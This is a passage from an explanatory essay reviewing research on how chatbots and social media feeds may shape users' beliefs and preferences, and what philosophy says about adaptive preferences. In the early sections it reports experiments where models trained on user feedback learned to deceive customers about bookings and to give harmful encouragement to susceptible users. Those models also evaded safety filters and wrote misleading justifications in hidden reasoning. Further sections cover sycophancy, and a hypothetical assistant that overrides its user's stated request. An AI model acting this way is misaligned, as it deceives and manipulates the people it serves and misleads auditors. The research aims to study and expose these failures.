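Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky acts. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. This is somewhat surprising, because the method could only reinforce answers the model produced, and at first it rarely produced harmful ones.

In the booking setting, the user's preferences don't change. She wants a table, and the model deceives her about whether she has one. In the personal and political settings, the users already have the urges and opinions that the model learns to endorse. The advice setting comes closest to preference shaping, because the user begins undecided, acts on what the model tells her, and is then in a better mood when she rates the rest of the conversation. But the researchers wrote that reaction into the simulation, so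 the simulation can't show how real people respond.

Most of this happened with horizons of only one or two steps. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. They suspect their method was too weak to make use of the longer horizon.

The trained models also had a hidden space to write out their reasoning. Some of what they wrote was consistent with a plan to manipulate the user, but more often they wrote distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded. An auditor looking there for intent might therefore find a sincere-sounding argument that the advice was good for the user.

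### Targeting the susceptible few

Most people would probably give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged them to do something dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in the personal-problems setting, in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The model received notes on each user's history and character, and it learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

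In one pair of test cases, a user worried that his temper was hurting his family and staff. When the notes suggested he was independent, the model praised him for admitting the problem and offered to help with it. When they suggested he was gullible, it told him the people around him were to blame.

Some invented numbers show why training favours this. Suppose good advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the approval rates are:

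| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

The model would do best to advise everyone well unless it could identify the susceptible users. If it could, it could gain 1.2 percentage points by mistreating those users, and a company that watched only the average would see a small improvement.

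Similar targeting can emerge from subtler clues than a note that someone is gullible. In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the model could pick them out by arbitrary traits, slight differences in their first messages, or what they wrote next, although it was sometimes less able to tell them from other users.

### Which safeguards failed

The researchers first tried to preserve the model's good behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. This made little difference to the harm, even when the examples accounted for as much as 75% of the data.

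They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the settings on personal problems and politics, the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases the filter let through.

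Filtering could stop the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie the customer would eventually have discovered, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. If a customer wanted a festival pass but had mentioned a slight worry about subtitles, the model might tell her that a whole weekend of them would be tiring. The filter missed this, and the customer could leave believing that she had changed her own mind.

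Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the damage either. Even models trained only with susceptible users often scored no worse for sycophancy or toxic language than before. On these tests, the model that targeted 2% of users was indistinguishable from the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour largely in place, so it could make a company more confident in a model that was little safer.

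All the users in these experiments were language models told how to react, and real people might be harder to please with bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of users need to react this way for the result to hold. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on raters' approval had similar effects on real people when less was at stake. And they note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on users' feedback. That is suggestive, but those platforms also offer companionship, which may attract vulnerable people.

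### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 widely used models and then its effects on people. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all the selected posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

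The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Afterwards, participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. These are the differences between the sycophantic and critical versions:

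| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, advice labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

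The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew the facts and had already formed an opinion. Labelling the advice as AI-generated made people trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

People also rated the sycophantic answers about 9–15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. A company that trained on ratings or selected for return visits would therefore have a reason to keep the sycophancy. However, the experiment measured only whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

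These results show changes in what people believed about a conflict and intended to do about it, but not a lasting change in preferences. Someone who no longer wants to apologise to her sister may care about her as much as ever but believe she has nothing to apologise for. The greater wish to return to the chatbot also doesn't mean that it created a taste for agreement, since people who already had that taste would have answered the same way.

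The design also cannot show which version of the chatbot changed people's responses. It included no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral answers as agreement, so some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people less sure of themselves. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel better.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

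*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. At one extreme it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user, while at the other it was cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to talk about either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

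The trial tested a distinction that psychologists make between *liking* something, which means enjoying it, and *wanting* it, which means feeling driven to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots had fallen, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by about the same amount. Throughout the month, people found both about equally helpful.

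Signs of wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking chatbots and grew faster over the month, while the sense of being understood declined. But much of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, and sadness about that loss isn't quite the same as craving another conversation.

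The trial also measured how strongly people intended to seek companionship from AI in future. Those who had used relationship-seeking chatbots scored 5.8 points higher than those who had used cold ones, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was too small to distinguish from chance.

Of the chatbot studies here, this comes closest to showing a changed preference, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, asked the question before and after, and asked about future choices instead of current mood. But the cold chatbots may have put people off companionship, rather than the friendly ones making it more attractive. Participants may also have learned what such a chatbot is like, which zdgroff would not have counted as a new preference. The researchers did not check whether participants later sought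 AI companions.

Individuals varied, with liking and wanting rising together for 45% of participants and falling together for 18%. Another 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and it also appeared among users of the cold chatbots, so friendliness can't explain every case.

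Relationship-seeking chatbots briefly improved people's mood after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no measurable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the politics group improved while the personal group stayed the same.

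Ratings and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, about halfway between the model's normal behaviour and the warmest setting. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less friendly than that. On these figures, a developer who made such a model friendlier to improve its ratings would also move it toward the level that creates the most attachment.

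OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial in 2025, with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so this pattern doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

### What users approved of in real conversations

Trials can't show how often chatbots have such effects in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their own moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a single transcript rarely shows what happened to the user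 afterwards.

Severe cases were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations and distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. In a sample of this size, that would be roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations, respectively. Severe cases were more common when people discussed relationships or health. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, called someone's partner toxic, or wrote whole series of romantic messages that the user apparently sent unchanged.

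Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave the more disempowering of two answers the higher score.

According to Anthropic, however, users tended to rate conversations poorly when they had apparently acted on what Claude told them. Some who had sent messages written by Claude came back to say that the words weren't theirs and that they should have trusted their own intuition. We would expect this if a rating given straight after an answer reflects its immediate appeal but not its consequences. But people whose messages were well received had less reason to return and report it, so the later ratings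 may be too negative.

The study doesn't measure whether users' preferences changed. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband, accepts the verdict and gives it a thumbs-up may have adopted new values, or she may have wanted permission for a decision she had already made. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings could partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

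### When warmth and agreement help

Some people defend warmth in chatbots. Kirk and colleagues cite research reporting that chatbots improve people's mood, reduce loneliness, give advice without judging and even ease suicidal thoughts. *Characterizing the spiral* notes that people who use chatbots for their mental health describe kind, validating answers as a good experience. Someone awake at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and even a brief improvement in mood is worth something.

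Chatbots are also sometimes right to agree with their users. A woman who blames herself for a quarrel that her sister started needs to hear that she did nothing wrong, and a chatbot trained to push back might make her feel worse for no reason. Cheng and colleagues mostly studied disputes in which other people had judged the user to be at fault, so their experiments provide little evidence about the harm done by too much criticism.

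A chatbot can also be friendly without agreeing with its user. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice, a friendly answer distorted people's judgement no more than a neutral one with the same content. A company could therefore keep the friendly tone and drop the undeserved endorsement. Users might still become attached, since in Kirk and colleagues' trial the friendliness itself increased people's wish for AI companionship. Whether that is bad depends partly on what the companionship replaces, and the trial found no harm to social health within a month.

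*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, separates the risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from companies' incentives. The observed risks include emotional reliance among some heavy users and unsafe answers in conversations about mental health. The review treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to test, not as established harm to the population.

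### Whether sycophancy has fallen

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process. By January 2026, according to Sharma and colleagues, developers often supplemented people's ratings with training examples generated from written descriptions of how a chatbot should behave, though human feedback was still central. A written rule against flattery can help counteract ratings that reward it. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, however, a filter that applied written principles didn't reliably prevent harmful behaviour.

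Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A classifier checked, for instance, whether Claude kept its position when a user objected and whether its praise matched the merit of an idea.

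This 9% isn't comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, so it doesn't show that sycophancy has fallen sharply. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so every endorsement counted as sycophancy. Anthropic looked at ordinary conversations, many of which may have given the model nothing to disagree with.

Other measures have risen, but they cover different things. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, but a chatbot can become friendlier without becoming less honest. In Claude's feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but they say that different people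 may have been giving feedback or that users may have come to trust AI more. Cheng and colleagues designed their tests for continuous monitoring, so asking each new generation of models the same questions would give a direct answer.

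## Whether social media feeds have changed what people want

Companies have ranked feeds for more than a decade, so if ranking changes people's tastes, it has had time to do so. It is hard to tell from records of what people click whether it has, because very different histories can produce the same record.

### One click record, four explanations

Imagine a small video service with 100 viewers, each of whom clicks on ten videos a month. In January, the 1,000 clicks divide equally between fast chess and Roman history. By December, 800 go to chess and 200 to history. At least four things could have happened:

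- *Tastes changed.* In January everyone liked both subjects equally. The service showed each viewer more of whatever happened to hold her attention first, and by December it had turned 80 of them into chess fans and 20 into history fans.
- *The service learned.* Eighty viewers always preferred chess and 20 always preferred history. In January the service didn't know who was who, so it showed everyone the same mix and people clicked on what was there. By December it shows each viewer her favourite.
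- *People left.* In January there were 50 chess fans and 50 history fans. Then 30 of the history fans quit and 30 new chess fans joined.
- *Supply changed.* Everyone still likes both subjects equally, but most of the lecturers have stopped uploading, and 80% of new videos are about chess.

Researchers could test the third explanation with membership records and the fourth with a count of uploads. Neither test would show whether the service changed its viewers' tastes or learned what they already were.

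The comparison zdgroff proposed could distinguish between these two explanations if the company also measured tastes at the start. It could show each new viewer a test page with equal numbers of chess and history videos, then randomly give her either the usual recommendations or a permanent equal mix. A year later, it would show everyone, including people who had quit, the same test page. If the usual recommendations had changed tastes, viewers who received them would have changed their choices more than the others did.

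Researchers have carried out parts of this design on real platforms by randomly assigning people to different feeds, so existing tastes and changes in supply should affect the groups equally. But they have mostly measured political attitudes, which are only a small part of what people want.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and researchers at Meta ran a series of experiments together. In one experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), they replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, uncivil posts in their feeds fell by 43% and posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook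 & Instagram Research Election Study*. Yet their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party didn't change detectably.

Another experiment kept the ranking but reduced the number of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 American Facebook users from late September to late December. Like-minded sources provided 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including ideological extremity, hostility between parties and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

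In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers removed reshared posts from one group's feeds for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Those users saw much less political news, but their attitudes stayed the same. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* also reports no detectable effects from removing political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks before the election.

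Together these results are strong evidence that ordinary changes to a Facebook feed don't quickly change people's politics, but weaker evidence about what a drastic change would do. Uncivil posts originally made up about 3% of the feed, so a 43% cut removed little more than one post in a hundred. Political posts of any kind made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, criticised the timing of the chronological-feed experiment. She argued that by the autumn of 2020 many users had already joined huge groups whose posts would also flood a chronological feed. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that Meta had also introduced some of its most aggressive election safeguards by then. If those safeguards made the ranked feed milder than usual, the experiment would have understated the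 ranked feed's normal effect. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan, but neither arrangement addresses the timing objection.

### Recommendations on YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos, so that they could control what it recommended. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) explain how it worked in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the paper with three of the experiments. Each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some participants got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they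 had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* found that one-sided recommendations changed which videos people picked and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. The four experiments involved nearly 9,000 people and used recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes. That may be enough to change someone's mind about the minimum wage, but few people acquire or lose a taste so quickly. The experiments also didn't test long-term exposure or effects on especially susceptible people.

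Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked what people would have watched if they had simply followed YouTube's recommendations. They used bots, programs that log in and play videos as a person would. For each of 125 real viewing histories, four bots began by watching the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had identical information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had chosen. The other three followed recommendations, by taking the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers treated the difference as a measure of what the person wanted:

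preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

On average, bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots kept watching. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

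This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing viewers toward ever more extreme videos in early 2023, when the bots ran. It doesn't show where the viewers' tastes came from. Suppose recommendations had turned a man into a fan of far-right videos in 2017, before YouTube made its recommendations milder in 2019. A bot that copied his recent history would get recommendations more moderate than his own choices, and the calculation would count the whole difference as his own preference. The bots also had no tastes to change, so the experiment couldn't measure how YouTube's recommendations affect what people want.

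Some older evidence fits the opposite view. Liu and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Ribeiro and others, which covered nearly six million commenters on 349 YouTube channels. People who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. Their tastes may have changed, but they might have found the more extreme channels without any recommendation.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

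*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that changed how much hostile political content people saw on X, whereas the Facebook experiments changed whose posts people saw. It did not need the platform's permission because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension then moved those posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others.

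The experiment took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, the first version of the paper. It lasted ten days, and the extension left the feeds alone for the first three. On the day after it ended, participants rated how warmly they felt about supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100:

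| Change to the feed | People, including controls | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 727 | −91% | +2.1 points |
| Extra hostile posts inserted | 529 | +23% | −2.5 points |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each of these shifts is as large as three or more years of the rise in Americans' hostility to the other party. This comparison describes the size of the shifts, not how long they last. During the experiment, people also felt angrier and sadder when they saw more hostile posts, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey.

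The estimates are also imprecise. The true gain in warmth could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4 points. Adding 23% more hostile posts had about as much effect as removing 91% of them, which is strange unless people respond much more to additions. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the experiment took place at the most heated stage of an election campaign, among people who already saw a lot of political content.

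Even so, the experiment suggests one reason the Facebook results were different. Hostile posts made up about 11% of these people's feeds, and the extension removed nearly all of them from view. The Facebook experiments mostly changed the mix of sources in feeds that already contained little incivility.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Ranked feeds are now so common that experimenters usually have to study the algorithm by removing it for people who are used to it. On X, researchers could also test the effect of adding it, because in 2023 users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited 4,965 active American users, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed, and paid each of them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

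The table shows how many percentage points people who switched differed from people who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
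| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switching it on nor switching it off affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt to the other party.

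Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for why switching the algorithm on had a different effect from switching it off. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. The researchers calculated that if the newly exposed users had returned to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never switched. Haugen's point about Facebook groups is similar, since people who have joined a group keep getting its posts after the ranking stops.

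The experiment does not show directly that the effects last, because the researchers didn't switch anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back again. They inferred persistence by comparing two groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast in results, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like being in control. Moving some of the users newly exposed to the algorithm back to the chronological feed for another seven weeks would have tested persistence much better.

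Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects on Facebook of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a shift slightly smaller than the one on X. The comparison is rough, because the two teams asked about different attitudes on different platforms.

### From weeks to years

A three-month experiment can miss an effect that builds up slowly. How much it can miss depends on how fast the effect fades. Suppose some part of a feed pushes an attitude by m standard deviations every month, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives from each month to the next. If experimenters remove that part of the feed for one group, after n months the two groups will differ by

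m(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

Now suppose the experiment rules out a difference of 0.12 after three months. These are the largest effects that could still exist:

| Share surviving each month | Monthly push | Eventual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.04 | 4.8 after ten years, and still growing |

Three months is nearly long enough to settle the question if half the effect fades every month, but if nothing fades, we can learn very little from the experiment about what happens over a decade. Habits of phone use seem to fade faster than the rate in the first row, since only about a third of the change in the *Digital Addiction* experiment persisted into the next three weeks. Tastes and opinions may last longer.

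The formula assumes that each month's push is the same size. But a feed may already have changed some people as much as it can. Taking it away from them would then make no difference at first, even if its original effect was large.

Experiments on individual feeds also miss some effects on the whole population. A user whose feed is changed still reads friends, newspapers and politicians who write for the usual ranking. If that ranking has led them to express more anger, both groups in the experiment will read it, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect, as in the Twitter audit. To measure it, a company would have to change the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen cities and compare those cities with others.

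Anyone who believes feeds have strong effects should say in advance how large an effect they expect and when it should appear. Otherwise they can dismiss any experiment that finds no effect as too short or too narrow. If someone predicts a shift of 0.2 standard deviations after two years, a two-year experiment that rules out a shift of that size is evidence against the prediction. Those who claim that feeds have already transformed people have even less room to argue that the effect needs more time, because they say it has already happened.

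Slow effects should also be partly visible in shorter experiments. They should usually grow between the first month and the third, and be larger for people who see more of the relevant posts. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant difference in effects according to how much political or like-minded content people had seen beforehand. The objection that experiments are too short applies equally to positive findings. If ten days on X can't show that a feed is harmless over ten years, they can't show that it is harmful either.

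### Russell's conjecture and the sceptics

Russell claimed more specifically that feeds make people more extreme because extreme people's clicks are easier to predict. Sceptics dispute several parts of this claim, and the experiments test some of those parts better than others.

One objection is that people are hard to change, as zdgroff argued in 2021. The experiments on Facebook and YouTube support this for political attitudes over periods of up to three months. The reranking experiment on X is a partial exception, because it shows that a feed can make people more hostile. However, the researchers chose which posts to promote, so the experiment does not show that optimising for engagement would do the same.

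X's own algorithm did change opinions, and it showed more conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans. Republicans and independents seem to have moved to the right, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. On Russell's account, an algorithm that made people predictable by pushing them toward the nearest extreme should have moved Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right. A simpler explanation for the results is that people who were open to conservative arguments saw more of them.

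Sceptics also argue that people with extreme tastes seek out extreme material. The bot experiment supports this for YouTube since 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also cite research finding that the closure of Parler, a right-wing social media site, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed, because they found it elsewhere. People who go looking for conspiracy theories after their feed has gone clearly want them, but none of this evidence rules out that the feed gave them that taste.

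It is less clear whether companies gain anything from extreme users. In the reranking experiment, hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, and adding or removing them had no statistically significant effect on engagement. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect would be small, but their figures don't quite justify that. People shown extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and people shown fewer reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. These differences could be due to chance, but a company would care about them if they were real.

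None of these experiments tests the central part of the conjecture, that extreme users are more predictable. A company could test it by comparing how accurately its model predicts the clicks of moderates and extremists who use the service equally often. They need to be matched on use because heavy users leave more data, which makes them easier to predict whatever their views. Even if extremists proved more predictable, training might favour extreme posts simply because they get clicks straight away, as a commenter told zdgroff.

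The field evidence is also a reason for caution about the simulation described earlier, in which a recommender polarised left-wing users by showing them right-wing posts. According to Piccardi and colleagues, showing people more from the other side increased polarisation in one large field experiment and reduced it in another. A real recommender's use of the same tactic might therefore work on some users and backfire on others.

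None of this refutes the weaker argument that preferences drift toward high-scoring ones unless something prevents it. YouTube's 2019 changes were meant to reduce borderline videos, so an audit of its later recommendations tests a system with safeguards. But this doesn't support Russell's claim about what feeds actually do, because if the safeguards work, YouTube's current recommendations aren't having the effect he described.

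### Tastes, attention and standards

An experiment that measures only political opinions would miss other changes in what people want. A woman can come to like fast chess, lose patience with lectures and expect a joke every ten seconds without changing her opinion of either political party.

The study of X's algorithm contains some evidence about tastes that are less political. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of the posts in the ranked feed and 42% in the chronological one. If exposure had quickly given people a taste for entertainment, those who switched to the ranked feed might have followed more entertainers. After seven weeks, entertainers made up no detectably larger share of the accounts they followed. However, people have little reason to follow an entertainer whose posts already appear in their feed.

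The same people did start following more conservative activists, which was a choice and not just a survey answer. But they may have always liked that sort of post and only now discovered who wrote it, which by zdgroff's standard would be new information rather than a new preference.

When Nyhan and colleagues reduced the number of posts Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, people engaged with fewer of these posts in total but with a larger share of those they still saw. For instance, someone who used to react to five out of 100 such posts might now react to four out of 67, which raises her rate from 5% to about 6%. If seeing fewer of these posts had weakened her taste for them, we would expect the rate to fall. But the algorithm may have kept the posts she was most likely to react to, which would raise the rate even if her taste had weakened a little.

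There is even less evidence about attention. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when Guess and colleagues gave them a chronological feed, but they may have found it duller, with no change in their patience. Experimenters could test patience by giving both groups the same hour-long lecture, away from the platform, and recording when each person stopped watching. To test standards, they could ask people to rate the same few videos before the experiment and several months later. Lower ratings could mean either higher standards or less enjoyment, so the experimenters should also offer people another video of the same kind and see who wants it.

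## Which preferences should count when a system can change them

Even if an experiment proved that a feed had changed someone's tastes, it would not settle whether the change had wronged her. Alice's case is difficult because she ends up happy. She asked her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but the assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothed her worries about her health instead of holding her to that request. Suppose that a year later she orders fast food most evenings, feels no guilt about it, and tells her friends how helpful the assistant has been.

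Alice's contentment can't settle whether the assistant served her well. There is some reason to take her at her word, since she has to live with the guilt or without it, and people are entitled to stop caring about things. But her worry was about her health, and soothing her did nothing for that. A doctor who talked a patient out of worrying about a lump without examining it would also have a contented patient. If Alice was perfectly healthy and was making herself miserable over an occasional burger, the same soothing words would have been good advice, and she would be just as content.

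### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A preference is *adaptive* in this sense when it adjusts to what is available without the person intending or noticing it. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and with learning from experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country won't change her mind just because a city flat becomes available, whereas the fox would presumably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

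This suggests a test for feeds. If a viewer lost interest in Roman history after a service stopped showing her lectures on it, the service could put them back on her homepage for a few weeks. If her interest returned, she had probably adapted to what was on offer. The test works less well for Alice, because the assistant changed how she felt about vegetables while they were still available to her.

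Martha Nussbaum looks at what people lack as well as how they came to accept it. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in rural India, without reliable clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme raised the subject. She argues that such acceptance doesn't justify the conditions, which she judges by a list of things everyone should be able to have or do, such as good health, education and taking part in politics. By this standard, Alice's contentment counts for little if her health is failing, but the list gives no reason to prefer Roman history to fast chess.

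Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) sets narrower criteria. A preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her, and she would probably give it up in better ones. Khader wants outsiders to treat the suspicion as a reason to talk to the person, not to overrule her. Someone could check the last criterion for Alice by giving her accurate information about her health and a few months with an assistant that gains nothing from her satisfaction.

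One objection to these accounts is that they let outsiders override people's own judgement. When disabled people say their lives are good, others who know less about those lives often reply that they have merely adapted. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational, and proposes telling good ones from bad by whether the person endorses them. This test protects people from condescension, but it doesn't help with Alice, who endorses her new preference because of what the assistant did.

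### When no policy suits every version of a person

Carroll and colleagues define this kind of conflict precisely. Let EU_θ(π) be the total that a person in state of mind θ would expect a policy π to earn if she scored every step herself, including steps at which she would be in some other state of mind:

EU_θ(π) = expected value of Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy has the highest EU_θ for every state of mind the person could reach. Here are some invented scores for Alice, measured against having no assistant at all:

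| Policy | Worried Alice | Contented Alice |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse her unhealthy orders | +10 | −5 |
| Soothe her and place the orders | −20 | +15 |
| Suggest a tastier healthy dinner | +2 | +1 |

Worried Alice would choose refusal and contented Alice would choose soothing, so the situation is ambiguous. Refusal wins if the columns are added, with a total of 5. But if contented Alice expressed the same feelings in numbers twice as large, soothing would win 10 to 0. There is no agreed way to put the two sets of numbers on one scale.

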